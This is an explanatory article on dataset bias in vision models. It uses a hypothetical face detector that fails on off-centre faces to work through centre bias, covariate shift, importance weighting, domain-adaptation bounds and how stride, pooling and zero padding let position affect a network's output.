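# Dataset bias in vision models: why a good test score can fail on images with different statistics, such as off-centre faces

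## How a vision model is trained and tested, and what image statistics are

Dataset bias is a regularity in a collection of images that comes from how people gathered them and may not hold elsewhere. Vision models, programs that take an image and return a label, a location or both, tend to learn such regularities in training. An affected model usually scores high on held-out images from the same collection as its training images, but much lower on images taken or selected in another way.

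The developer of a hypothetical face model has gathered 10,000 photographs with one face each and 10,000 without a face. Most of the face photographs are portraits, so in 9,800 of them the centre of the face falls in the middle third of the frame, both horizontally and vertically. The network takes a whole photograph and outputs a confidence between 0 and 1 that a face is present, along with a box around the face. It scores well on test photographs from the same collection, but in pictures of a living room, where people stand at the sides of the frame, it misses many faces near the edge. These faces are off-centre, meaning that their centres are away from the image centre, but they lie fully inside the image, so missing pixels cannot explain the failure.

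*Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the open online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, describes a similar case. A face detector does well on every benchmark but fails on close-ups in which the face fills the picture, because the training set had none. The chapter gives no figures or source for the story, so it illustrates the pattern but doesn't show how common it is.

### Training and the random split

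A network's behaviour depends on its weights, often millions of adjustable numbers. Training sets them. A program runs a small batch of photographs through the network, compares the outputs with the right answers and computes a loss, a number that grows with the error. For the face model the loss would combine two errors, a wrong verdict on whether there is a face and a badly placed box. The program then nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the loss and moves on to the next batch. Over n training images x with correct answers y, it is trying to make this quantity small:

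average loss = (1/n) × [loss(f(x₁), y₁) + … + loss(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

Statisticians call this average the empirical risk. The developer cares about the risk, which is the expected loss over the whole population from which the images came. Dive into Deep Learning explains that nobody has the whole population, so developers lower the empirical risk and hope that the risk falls with it. For the hypothetical model, the population is the photographs that this developer would have collected, which is narrower than all photographs with faces.

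Low training loss alone is poor evidence that a model will work on new images, since a large network can memorise the ones it was trained on. The standard method is therefore to shuffle the collection, train on, say, four fifths of it and test on the rest. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), an overview of how networks come to rely on cues that predict the label only in their training data, explains that this method assumes training and test images come from the same distribution. They do if the same process generates both sets and the same process samples them, and shuffling ensures this. Such a test set is called i.i.d., for "independent and identically distributed". A model can score well on it by being roughly right only on the kinds of image that make up most of the distribution.

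In the face example, 200 of the 20,000 photographs show a face outside the middle third. A random fifth of the collection will contain about 40 of these, and rarely fewer than 25 or more than 55. The other 1,960 or so test faces are centred, like most of the training faces. Shuffling the photographs before splitting them makes the test set likely to resemble the whole collection, including its biases.

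In *Is My Dataset Biased?*, an invited talk at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Saenko concluded that every dataset has some bias because no finite dataset covers all the variation in the world. Tests on data from the same distribution hide this bias. For example, a pedestrian detector trained on pictures of people on the sidewalk could fail on jaywalkers.

Vangala, Peddi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims*, studied a public collection of children's chest X-rays labelled "normal" or "pneumonia", which comes with an official test set. They trained a classifier without the X-ray images, using only properties of the files: pixel dimensions, aspect ratio, file size, bytes per pixel, colour mode and compression settings. They first tested it by five-fold cross-validation, training on four fifths of the training pool and testing on the remaining fifth,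 five times over. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the scores on sick and on healthy children, was 0.992. On the official test set, the same method scored 0.496, about the same as random guessing.

Pooling this collection and splitting it again at random could preserve a cue that has nothing to do with lungs. The result shows that the cue was available, but not that classifiers working from the X-rays used it. Vangala and colleagues also trained a classifier to guess which part of the collection an image came from, and scored it on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.697 when distinguishing the training pool from the official test set (0.898 on the normal X-rays alone), but only 0.542 on two parts that the researchers had split off from the training pool themselves, which means those parts were nearly indistinguishable. The researchers could not determine why the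 official test set differs, because the released data lack the necessary records.

Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020) found in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* that randomly splitting language data into training and test sets gave over-optimistic scores. A split can be made deliberately harder, for example by training on short sentences and testing on long ones, but even the worst-case splits often underestimated the error on newly gathered samples. They recommend using several independently collected test sets. Their evidence concerns text, so it applies to photographs only by analogy, though the analogy is fairly close.

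### Image statistics

Image statistics are the distributions of measurable properties, such as the position of a face, over a set of images. Two sets can have different distributions of face positions even if every picture looks ordinary.

Position is the centre of the object's box, given as a fraction of the image's width and height. Size is usually the area of the box divided by the area of the image, so a 56 × 56 pixel face in a 224 × 224 pixel image has size 1/16. Background is whatever surrounds the object. Blur depends on focus, motion and the lens. Lighting varies in brightness and direction, and colour depends on the camera as much as on the scene. *SNAP* (2025), a benchmark for the effects of capture conditions, lists object class, size, background and viewpoint among the known biases of classification datasets, and notes that only a few studies have looked at camera settings.

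Any of these can become a shortcut. Dive into Deep Learning describes a company that trained a roadside detector for self-driving cars partly on images from a game engine. The detector worked on rendered test images but failed in a real car, because the engine had drawn every roadside with the same texture. The chapter also retells the old story of an army tank detector that had learned to tell morning shadows from noon light instead of detecting tanks. It cites no source for either story, and the tank story may well be apocryphal.

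Image properties are also often correlated. A person at the edge of a group photograph is often smaller, partly turned away, or stretched by a wide-angle lens. So if a model does worse on faces near the border, the cause may be their position or their appearance, and comparing scores alone is not enough to tell which.

### Why the subject is in the middle

Centre bias, also called photographer's bias, is the tendency for objects to appear in the middle of photographs and dataset images. Szabó and Horváth (2023), in *Mitigating the Bias of Centered Objects in Common Datasets*, attribute it to how people see. Only the fovea, a small region of the retina, gives sharp vision, so people point it at whatever matters to them, and they also find pictures with a central subject more pleasing. This explanation is plausible, but the paper does not test it.

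Rules of composition also keep subjects away from the edges of the frame. *Centered Masking for Language-Image Pre-Training* (2024) discusses the two best-known ones. Centre composition puts the subject in the middle. The rule of thirds divides the frame into nine equal parts and puts the subject on the dividing lines or where they cross, which is off-centre but still well away from the border.

*On the Distribution of Salient Objects in Web Images* (2015) found that the main object's distance from the image centre plausibly follows a half-Gaussian, one side of a bell curve with its peak at zero, and that no direction is preferred. Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, plotted the object boxes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and found a slightly different pattern. Most box centres lie near the middle of the image, some lie along the horizontal and vertical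 axes, and hardly any are in the corners.

People tend to look at the middle of a picture. *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (Chew, Huang and colleagues, 2026) summarises research on human gaze that attributes this to two causes, which are easy to confuse: photographers put things there, and observers start looking there whatever the picture shows. The paper uses "center bias" to mean something else, the loss of accuracy that some models suffer on off-centre objects. Centre bias in the data may cause this loss, but that needs separate evidence.

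Cropping a photograph around its subject after the shot also moves the subject to the middle. Face datasets often contain aligned faces, which means that software has found each face, then rotated, scaled and cropped the image so that the eyes and mouth fall at fixed places. With aligned faces, a network that compares identities or expressions needs fewer examples, because it no longer has to handle faces at every position and angle. However, the position of the face then hardly varies, and any face the software fails to find is left out of the dataset.

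Tests can also crop the edges of images. A common preparation step, which Chew and colleagues describe, shrinks the image until its shorter side is, for instance, 224 pixels long, then keeps only the central square. A landscape photograph in the usual 4:3 format loses an eighth of its width on each side. A face in one of those strips never reaches the network, so the test cannot count it as a miss.

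### From pixels to an answer

A computer stores a photograph as a grid of numbers. A convolution filter is a much smaller grid of weights, often 3 × 3. The network lays it over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it, sums the products and adds a constant. *Convolutional Networks*, a teaching text, interprets the result as a measure of how strongly the patch matches a pattern. For example, if the constant is zero, a filter with −1 in its left column, 0 in the middle and +1 on the right gives zero on a plain wall and a large positive number where a dark area on the left meets a bright one on the right.

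Sliding the filter across the whole image produces a feature map, a grid of such responses. Later layers apply new filters to the feature maps of earlier ones, so that responses to edges combine into responses to eyes and eventually to faces. Because the weights are the same everywhere, moving a face ten pixels to the right should move its responses by the same amount. This property is called translation equivariance. It holds only roughly near the border, because the filter there covers zeros that the network adds around the image (zero padding).

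Stride is how far the filter moves at each step. In an example from Dive into Deep Learning's *Padding, Stride, and Dilation*, a 3 × 3 filter with a stride of 2 and one ring of padding turns an 8 × 8 input into a 4 × 4 map. Five such halvings reduce a 224 × 224 pixel image to a 7 × 7 map, in which neighbouring cells correspond to points 32 pixels apart in the image.

Pooling condenses a map further by replacing each small block of responses with the block's maximum or average, which requires no weights. Dive into Deep Learning's *Pooling* points out that the maximum stays the same as long as the strongest response remains inside its block, which gives some tolerance to small shifts. Global pooling takes one maximum or average over the entire map, so it discards location. The final layer then turns a weighted sum of the remaining values into an answer.

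How the model's answer should change when the face moves depends on the task. If the model only has to decide whether an image contains a face, its answer should be translation invariant, meaning it stays the same when the input shifts. A box drawn around the face has to move with it, so a network that outputs boxes must keep the location information that global pooling would discard.

### Three kinds of model and how to score them

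A whole-image classifier gives one label for the entire picture and is usually scored by accuracy, the share of pictures it labels correctly. A detector returns boxes, each with a confidence. An attribute classifier takes a face that something else has already found and cropped, and outputs properties such as "glasses" or "smiling". The hypothetical face model combines a classifier with a very simple detector. If off-centre faces caused errors, a whole-image classifier would wrongly output "no face", a detector would miss the face or misplace its box, and an attribute classifier would output a wrong attribute with no sign that the crop was at fault.

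A common rule accepts a predicted box if its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box is at least 0.5. IoU is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. If both boxes measure 100 × 100 pixels and the predicted one is 20 pixels too far to the right, they share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67. If the error is 50 pixels, the IoU drops to 0.33.

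Recall is the share of true faces that the detector found, and precision is the share of its boxes that are correct. Both depend on how low a confidence one is willing to accept. Average precision (AP) removes that choice by going down the list of boxes from the most to the least confident. Imagine a test with five photographs, four of which contain a face:

| Photograph | Confidence | IoU | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
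|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portrait | 0.95 | 0.90 | yes | 1/1 | 1/4 |
| Portrait | 0.90 | 0.80 | yes | 2/2 | 2/4 |
| Wall clock, no face | 0.70 | – | no | 2/3 | 2/4 |
| Portrait | 0.60 | 0.67 | yes | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Face at the left edge | 0.30 | 0.33 | no | 3/5 | 3/4 |

AP takes the precision at each correct box, counts zero for a face the detector missed, and averages over the four faces: (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4 = 0.69, or 69 on a scale of 0 to 100. Benchmarks smooth the curve differently, which shifts the result a little. The acceptance rule can matter far more. If an IoU of 0.3 were enough, the same five boxes would score 89. The one missed face was at the edge, but you can't tell that from either score.

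### Other meanings of "bias"

In public debate, a biased face model usually means one that works worse for some groups of people. Demographic bias in a dataset is a kind of dataset bias in which the regularity concerns age, sex, skin colour or a similar trait. Dive into Deep Learning gives a first-hand example of a startup that wanted a blood test for a disease of older men and took its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could have separated the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels or diet, without using any signs of the disease.

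*Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing* (2022) describes an experiment that created such a bias on purpose. The researchers randomly dropped chest X-rays from a training set, with odds that depended on the patient's age and diagnosis, until patients with the condition and patients without it differed in age by about a decade. They altered no images, so selection alone caused the age bias, just as a preference for portraits causes the position bias in the face example. A collection can also include faces of every age and skin colour and still have all of them in the middle of the image.

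In statistics, bias is the difference between an estimate's expected value and the true value. The developer's test score is unbiased in this sense if she kept the test photographs out of training and did not use them to choose between models. It is then a fair estimate of how the network does on photographs from the same source, but photographs from other sources may have different statistics. The constant that a filter adds to its sum is also called a bias, but it is unrelated to statistical bias or dataset bias.

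## What theory says about test accuracy under a changed distribution

A model's accuracy on a set of photographs is an average, so it depends on which photographs are in the set as well as on the model. Take a test set in which every photograph shows one face, and count an answer as right if the model outputs "face". Then

accuracy = sum over all positions of (share of faces at that position) × (accuracy at that position)

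Suppose, using invented numbers, that every face is either centred or off-centre, and that the model finds 98% of the centred faces and 40% of the off-centre ones. In its own test set, the held-out part of its collection, 97% of faces are centred, slightly fewer than in the earlier example. The living-room photographs are a shifted test set, meaning one with different image statistics, and only 30% of their faces are centred.

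| Test set | From centred faces | From off-centre faces | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own test set | 0.97 × 98 = 95.1 | 0.03 × 40 = 1.2 | 96.3% |
| Living rooms | 0.30 × 98 = 29.4 | 0.70 × 40 = 28.0 | 57.4% |

The score falls by 38.9 points although the model is the same. The drop equals the change in the share of centred faces (0.67) times the difference in accuracy between the two positions (58 points). There would be no drop if the model were equally accurate at both positions, or if both sets had the same share of centred faces.

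The model's score on its own test set barely depends on off-centre faces. It would be 95.1% if the model missed all of them and 98.1% if it found all of them. Between the same two cases, the living-room score would rise from 29.4% to 99.4%.

This calculation assumes that accuracy at each position is the same in both sets. But faces at the side of a living room may be smaller than the off-centre faces in the developer's own test set, and the model may find only 25% of them. The living-room score would then be 46.9%. Of the 49.4-point drop, 38.9 points would come from the new mix of positions and 10.5 from lower accuracy at the same position. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) and *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) similarly split losses into a part due to different inputs and a part due to a different relation between inputs and labels. The split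 depends on what the developer records as the input. If the developer records only position, the effect of a change in face size is counted in the second part, even though no label has changed.

### Covariate shift and other kinds of change

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of the inputs, P(x), while the correct label for each input, given by P(y | x), stays the same. The living-room photographs fit this description because a face at the edge of a picture still has the label "face".

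Label shift is a change in how common each label is, while the images with a given label look the same as before. For example, half of a developer's photographs might contain a face, but only one in a hundred frames from a security camera. The labelling rule can also change. If one dataset counts a face on a poster as a face and another doesn't, the same image will have different labels in each, and no network can match both labels.

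Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, point out that covariate shift is a strong assumption that nobody can verify statistically. The assumption seems safe for the question "is there a face?", since people rarely disagree about the answer. It is riskier for labels such as "smiling", because annotators of different datasets may follow different conventions.

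Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, note that under covariate shift, minimising the ordinary average loss still leads to the right parameters, given enough data, if some setting of the parameters reproduces the true rule exactly. If no setting does, training favours accuracy on inputs that are common in the training data over accuracy on rarer ones.

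### Reweighting the test images

Importance weighting estimates the score in a new setting from test images that the developer already has. Each image counts in proportion to how much more common its kind is in the new setting:

weight = (share in the new setting) / (share in the own test set)

To estimate error on a new set of images from an old one, we can weight each old image by its chance of being in the new set divided by its chance of being in the old one. Sample surveys use the same idea when some groups answer more often than others. Shimodaira's 2000 paper, *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, showed that this ratio is the best weight for fitting an imperfect model when the sample is large. Sugiyama and colleagues proved that the weighted error on held-out data is an almost unbiased estimate of error on the new set, for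 any model, loss or training method. This is because an image's chance of being in the old set cancels against the denominator of its weight, leaving its chance of being in the new one.

They also simulated a case in which the training points cluster around 1 on a line and the test points around 2. Over 1,000 repetitions, using ordinary cross-validation to choose a setting of the training method gave an average test error of 0.356. The weighted version gave 0.077, close to the 0.069 of the best possible choice.

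In the face example, the own test set might hold 1,000 faces, 970 of them centred and 30 off-centre. A centred face gets the weight 0.30 / 0.97 = 0.31, and an off-centre face gets 0.70 / 0.03 = 23.3. If the model finds 951 of the centred faces and 12 of the others, the weighted score is

(951 × 0.309 + 12 × 23.33) / 1,000 = 57.4%

This estimate equals the living-room accuracy in the table, and the developer obtained it without scoring any living-room photographs. However, 30 images now carry 70% of the total weight, so one more correct result among them would raise the estimate by 2.3 points.

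The effective sample size measures this weakness. *P3O* (2019), a paper on reinforcement learning, defines it as the number of samples drawn directly from the new distribution that would give an equally good estimate. The usual formula divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights:

1,000² / (970 × 0.309² + 30 × 23.33²) ≈ 61

So the 1,000 photographs from the old collection give an estimate about as precise as 61 photographs from living rooms would. The standard error is about 6 points, so the true accuracy could plausibly be between 45% and 70%. To match the precision of 1,000 living-room photographs, the developer would need about 16,400 from the old collection, and it would be much easier to photograph some off-centre faces.

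A common remedy is to cap the largest weights. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) gives a mathematical justification for this and other techniques. A cap of 10 would nearly double the effective sample size, to 116, but would also shift the estimate to 69%, because off-centre faces would again get too little weight.

Weighting by position alone assumes that off-centre faces are otherwise alike in both sets. The developer could also weight by size and blur, but nine positions, five sizes and five levels of blur make 225 combinations, and many would contain none of the 1,000 mostly centred portraits. If the inputs were whole images, she would need another model to estimate the weights. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) notes that much existing work assumes the weights either have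 an upper limit or are known exactly.

The same weights can go into the training loss, so that errors on rare faces count for more. Byrd and Lipton, in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018), tried weight ratios between 256:1 and 1:256 on several kinds of network. The weights had a clear effect early in training, but for most ratios the result eventually became indistinguishable from unweighted training. A penalty on large network parameters restored some of the effect. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated some of these experiments and reached consistent conclusions, and Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, gave a theoretical account of the effect. Roughly, a network that confidently gets every training image right has almost no loss left on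 any of them, so multiplying the loss on a rare face by 23 makes little difference.

### Positions that never occur

Importance weighting fails if a position never occurs in the model's own test set. The weight's denominator would be zero, and there would be no image to weight. Sugiyama and colleagues therefore assume that the weight is finite. They call their setting "weak" extrapolation, meaning prediction where training samples are few but not absent. Whatever can occur in the new setting must also be possible in the old one, a requirement that Breitholtz and Johansson call overlap.

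Suppose that 30% of living-room faces are centred, 60% are off-centre in places that the model's own test set covers, and 10% are in the corners, where that test set has no faces. With accuracies of 98% and 40%, the first two groups contribute 29.4 + 24.0 = 53.4 points. The corners could add anything from 0 to 10, so the score lies between 53.4% and 63.4%. More photographs from the same source would not narrow this range if none of them show a face in a corner. A program that rescales the available weights to average 1 would return 59.3% without a warning, but that figure is correct only if the model does as well in the corners as it does on average elsewhere.

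### An upper limit on the error

Statistical guarantees for a test score are normally based on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) explains that the standard guarantee no longer holds if the model is used on data from a different distribution. A guarantee for that case must include an extra term for the difference between the distributions.

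The best-known one comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. They call the old setting the source, S, and the new one the target, T. For any model h from a given class, such as all the networks obtainable by changing the weights of one architecture,

error on T ≤ error on S + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The error on S is what the own test set estimates, 3.7% in the face example.

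The divergence d(S, T) compares the source and target image distributions without using labels. Any two models in the class disagree on some share of source images and some share of target images. The divergence is twice the largest gap between these two shares across all pairs of models in the class.

The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single model in the class achieves. It is small if one rule works well in both settings, but can be large if the two datasets follow conflicting rules about posters.

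To prove the bound, let h* be the model that achieves λ. The target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the share of target images on which h and h* disagree. By the definition of d, this share is at most ½ d larger than the share on the source. The two models can disagree on a source image only if at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement on the source is at most the sum of their source errors. Adding these up gives the bound. The full theorem also has a term for the uncertainty from estimating d with a finite number of images.

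In the face example, suppose only the mix of face positions differs between the source and target images. One model in the class might accept any face and another only centred faces. They disagree on 3% of the source images and 70% of the target images, so half of d is 0.67. Even if λ is zero, the bound allows an error of 0.037 + 0.67 = 0.71. It therefore guarantees an accuracy of only 29%, while the actual accuracy is 57.4%.

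The bound is looser in realistic cases. Ben-David and colleagues approximate the divergence by training a classifier to tell source from target examples, much as the X-ray study in the previous section did with the parts of its collection. If the classifier is always right, half of d is 1, and the bound allows an error of 100%. A large network could probably separate studio portraits from living-room snapshots by lighting and background alone, even if it recognised faces equally well in both.

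Another difficulty is that estimating λ takes labelled target images, and with enough of those the developer could measure the target error directly. Ben-David and colleagues applied their theory to product reviews, with clothing as the target. Training on a more distant product type gave a higher error, consistent with the theory. But for books and DVDs, the estimated distance alone was well above one half, and they caution that their plots of the bound are not numerical proxies for the true error.

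Breitholtz and Johansson listed 25 such bounds and found that none of the papers they came from had computed the whole bound. They then computed four bounds for networks that classify handwritten digits and chest X-rays, in tasks they had built to satisfy covariate shift and overlap. All four were above 1, which made them uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Some became informative once the researchers used part of the training data to fix a reference point for the network's weights. The tightest bound that needs no target labels used importance weights, which the researchers treated as exactly known and which never exceeded about 11. In the face example the largest importance weight is 23.3, which would loosen that bound further.

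A better training method cannot remove the two extra terms. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that, without labelled target examples, neither a small divergence nor a small λ guarantees success, even under covariate shift. One of their examples uses evenly spaced points on a line. The odd-numbered points are the source, all labelled 0, and the even-numbered points are the target, all labelled 1. No point occurs in both sets, so covariate shift holds trivially. The two sets are also spread over the line in almost the same way, yet the best threshold rule for the source gets nearly every target point wrong.

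This is a worst case, and faces do not alternate with non-faces in this way. But as in the example, the exact same pixels practically never recur in photographs, so we can conclude very little about them from covariate shift in the strict sense. Accuracy depends on whether similar images have the same label and whether the network treats them as similar.

### Rules that fit the same photographs

At least two rules would let the face model do well on centred portraits:

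| Photograph | Rule "a face" | Rule "a face in the middle" |
|---|---|---|
| Centred face | face | face |
| No face | no face | no face |
| Off-centre face | face | no face |

If a collection has only centred faces, the last row never occurs. The two rules then have the same training loss and the same score on every random split, and gathering more photographs of the same kind doesn't change this.

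The developer's collection contains 200 off-centre faces among its 20,000 photographs. The rule "a face in the middle" is therefore 99% accurate on the collection instead of 100%, so moving away from that rule can improve training accuracy only slightly. A large network may achieve this improvement by memorising the 200 exceptions one by one. It could also learn an intermediate rule, such as one that requires clearer evidence for a face near the edge than for one in the middle. A model with such a rule might find 98% of centred faces and 40% of the others.

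*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* gives a general account of such rules by narrowing down the set of all possible rules in stages. Only some rules fit the training images, fewer also succeed on the dataset's own test set, and fewer still keep working on data that differ systematically. A shortcut passes the dataset's own test but fails on the different data, so in the Ben-David bound it has a low source error and a high target error. The divergence in the bound is also large, because the shortcut and the intended rule agree on the source and disagree on the target. Whether a rule is a shortcut depends on the target, so relying on "a face in the middle" would do no harm in a passport photo booth, where faces are centred.

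The overview includes a small experiment in which a simple network learned to tell stars from moons by position alone. In the training images, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when location no longer matched the label. It could also have separated the training images by shape, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Testing on images with the same arrangement could not show which of the three cues it had used.

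D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models with about the same score on its own test set. They distinguish this from cases in which a misleading cue improves that score. For example, surgeons draw ink marks around suspicious skin lesions, and a model that uses the marks predicts cancer better on hospital photographs than one that ignores them. With centred faces, the misleading rule brings no such advantage, but the data contain no photographs on which it would fail.

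To test for underspecification, researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that determines their starting weights and the order of the training images. The researchers then tested the copies on ImageNet pictures with strong artificial damage and on ObjectNet, a collection of pictures of familiar objects in unusual settings and arrangements.

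| Test images | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 networks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, undamaged | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

The networks scored almost the same on their own test set, but their scores varied far more on the pixelated pictures, and a network's ordinary score was a poor predictor of its score on those pictures. On average, two networks disagreed on 16% of ImageNet pictures and 51% of ObjectNet pictures. The researchers saw similar instability in ten versions of a model that detects eye disease, again with different random starts. These versions varied more on images from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test set.

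Most of the loss was common to all 50 networks, though, so the seed does not explain it. Average accuracy fell by 56 points on pixelated pictures, while the networks differed from each other by only a few points. These tests also did not move an object within an otherwise unchanged picture, so they don't measure how much networks differ in their sensitivity to position.

The rule a particular network learns from centred faces depends on its inductive bias, the assumptions built into its architecture and training, so none of these results determines it. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* states that a convolutional network, by design, could not have taken the location shortcut with the stars and moons. If that held for every convolutional network, the face model would find off-centre faces as easily as centred ones, and the 40% in the example could not occur. The breakdown by position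 shows how such a figure would affect the overall score, but the figure has to come from experiments.

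## How position enters a network's output

Real convolutional networks can take a location shortcut, even though their filter weights are the same everywhere in the image, because their strides, padding and final layers let position affect the output. Shared weights rule out the shortcut only in an idealised network.

### The ideal case

Write x for the input, F(x) for its feature map and T for a shift by s pixels. Translation equivariance means

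F(T x) = T F(x)

Shifting the image and then filtering it gives the same map as filtering it and then shifting the map. An output g is translation invariant if g(T x) = g(x).

To see why convolution is equivariant, take a single row of pixels and a filter with three weights, a, b and c. The output at position t is

y[t] = a·x[t−1] + b·x[t] + c·x[t+1]

Now shift the row s pixels to the right, so that position t holds what used to be at t − s. The new output at t is

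a·x[t−s−1] + b·x[t−s] + c·x[t−s+1] = y[t−s]

This is the old output, moved by s. The proof works because the weights do not depend on t. It also requires the filter to be applied at every pixel (a stride of one) and to cover only real pixels (no padding). After filtering, networks usually add a constant and then replace negative values with zero (ReLU). Both operations work the same way at every position, so they preserve equivariance, and so does stacking several such layers.

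Global pooling then averages the final map. An average doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so it is the same before and after the shift. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, point out that a network with a stride of one throughout would give the same output for a pattern and its shifted copy even if nothing similar occurred in training. A face model of this kind, trained only on centred faces, would find faces anywhere in the image. This holds only if no part of the response falls off the edge of the map.

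### Stride and pooling

Suppose a layer divides a row of eight values into pairs and keeps the larger value of each pair:

| Input | Output | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 0 1 1 0 0 0 0 | 0 1 0 0 | 0.25 |
| Shifted by one: 0 0 0 1 1 0 0 0 | 0 1 1 0 | 0.50 |
| Shifted by two: 0 0 0 0 1 1 0 0 | 0 0 1 0 | 0.25 |

Shifting the input by two cells moves the output by one, as it should, but shifting it by one cell puts the two ones in separate pairs, which changes the output's pattern and doubles its average.

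This effect is called aliasing. According to the sampling theorem, regular samples fully capture a signal only if their rate is at least twice its highest frequency. A bump two pixels wide has detail too fine to capture by sampling every second pixel, so the result depends on how the bump lines up with the grid. Azulay and Weiss proved that global pooling remains invariant under subsampling if the features vary slowly enough to satisfy the theorem, but nothing in an ordinary network ensures this. If a network halves its maps five times, exact equivariance holds only for shifts by multiples of 32 pixels in both directions, or one in 1,024 possible shifts.

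To measure the effect, Azulay and Weiss took six trained ImageNet classifiers and 1,000 random photographs, changed each photograph by one pixel and counted how often the top label changed. In one version, they cropped a random square from the photograph, then moved the square one pixel diagonally. In another, they shrank the photograph, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel. Across five of the networks, the label changed in 5% to 14% of cases with cropping and 11% to 29% with the black background. The cropping figures are probably more representative, because the networks had trained on crops but not on small pictures surrounded by black. Azulay and Weiss also trained classifiers on the output of intermediate layers. Those on early layers changed their label less than 5% of the time, and the rate rose with depth, as expected if subsampling causes the effect.

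Detectors have the same problem. Manfredi and Wang (2020), in *Shift Equivariance in Object Detection*, used the validation images of COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with labelled objects. They pasted each image into a slightly larger black frame at four positions, at most one pixel apart in each direction. A search program then picked one position per image, first to make the AP of the whole set as high as possible and then to make it as low as possible. The scores below count a box as correct at an IoU of 0.5:

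| Detector | Usual AP | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 56.7 | 53.9 | 59.0 |
| Faster R-CNN | 59.0 | 55.7 | 62.1 |
| CenterNet | 53.0 | 49.2 | 57.3 |

The search chose each image's position using the correct answers, so the full gap would not appear in practice. The usual score lies near the middle of each range, so a one-pixel shift helps on some images and hurts on others.

Richard Zhang proposed blurring feature maps before subsampling them, in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (2019). His version of max pooling takes the maximum at every position, blurs the result, and then drops every second value. In the example above, this means taking the larger of each value and its right-hand neighbour, blurring with weights of ¼, ½ and ¼, and keeping every second result. The original row gives 0.25, 1, 0.25, 0 and the shifted row gives 0, 0.75, 0.75, 0. Both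 sum to 1.5, so global averaging would now give the same result for both. But if the next layer subtracts 0.75 and sets negative values to zero, the first row keeps a single 0.25 and the second becomes all zeros. Blurring therefore reduces the problem without removing it. In Manfredi and Wang's tests, it shrank the gap between Faster R-CNN's highest and lowest scores from 6.4 to 4.6 points.

Aliasing alone is a poor explanation for a model that finds 98% of centred faces and 40% of the others. Its effect depends on how a face lines up with the sampling grid, which is the same across the image, so aliasing should make the output erratic everywhere. It could do more harm after training on aligned faces. If the eyes always fall on the same pixels, the training data contain only one alignment with the grid, and most shifts will produce feature patterns that did not occur in training.

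### Zero padding

Without padding, every 3 × 3 filter trims one pixel from each side of the map. Networks usually prevent this by surrounding the map with zeros. To see what the zeros do, take a row of six ones and repeatedly replace each value with the sum of itself and its two neighbours:

| | Zeros beyond the ends | No padding |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 1 1 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 1 1 1 |
| After one layer | 2 3 3 3 3 2 | 3 3 3 3 |
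| After two layers | 5 8 9 9 8 5 | 9 9 |
| After three layers | 13 22 26 26 22 13 | – |

The input is uniform, so all the differences in the padded column come from the zeros. After one layer, only the end cells differ from the rest, and each further layer spreads the difference one cell inward. After three layers, a cell's value is enough to work out its distance from the nearest end. In a real network, the effect spreads across the image faster because each cell in a deep feature map covers many pixels. On a 7 × 7 map of a 224 × 224 pixel image, each layer of 3 × 3 filters spreads the effect another 32 pixels inward, so four layers would bring it to the centre.

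A black border in the photograph doesn't have the same effect as zero padding. Szabó and Horváth note that black pixels can take on other values after the first layer, whereas padding inserts new zeros at every layer. They suspect that padding and max pooling caused the accuracy losses they measured when objects moved to the edge. When they padded with values from the opposite side of the feature map instead of zeros, image classifiers lost far less accuracy at the edge, which suggests that zero padding was a cause.

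Global pooling does not always remove information about position. For example, a filter that copies each value one place to the right turns 1 0 0 0 0 into 0 1 0 0 0, but it turns 0 0 0 0 1 into 0 0 0 0 0 because the 1 is shifted past the end. Global max pooling then gives 1 for the first row and 0 for the second. Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, showed that a network with a single 5 × 5 filter and global max pooling could learn to tell perfectly whether a patch was at the top left or the bottom right of an image.

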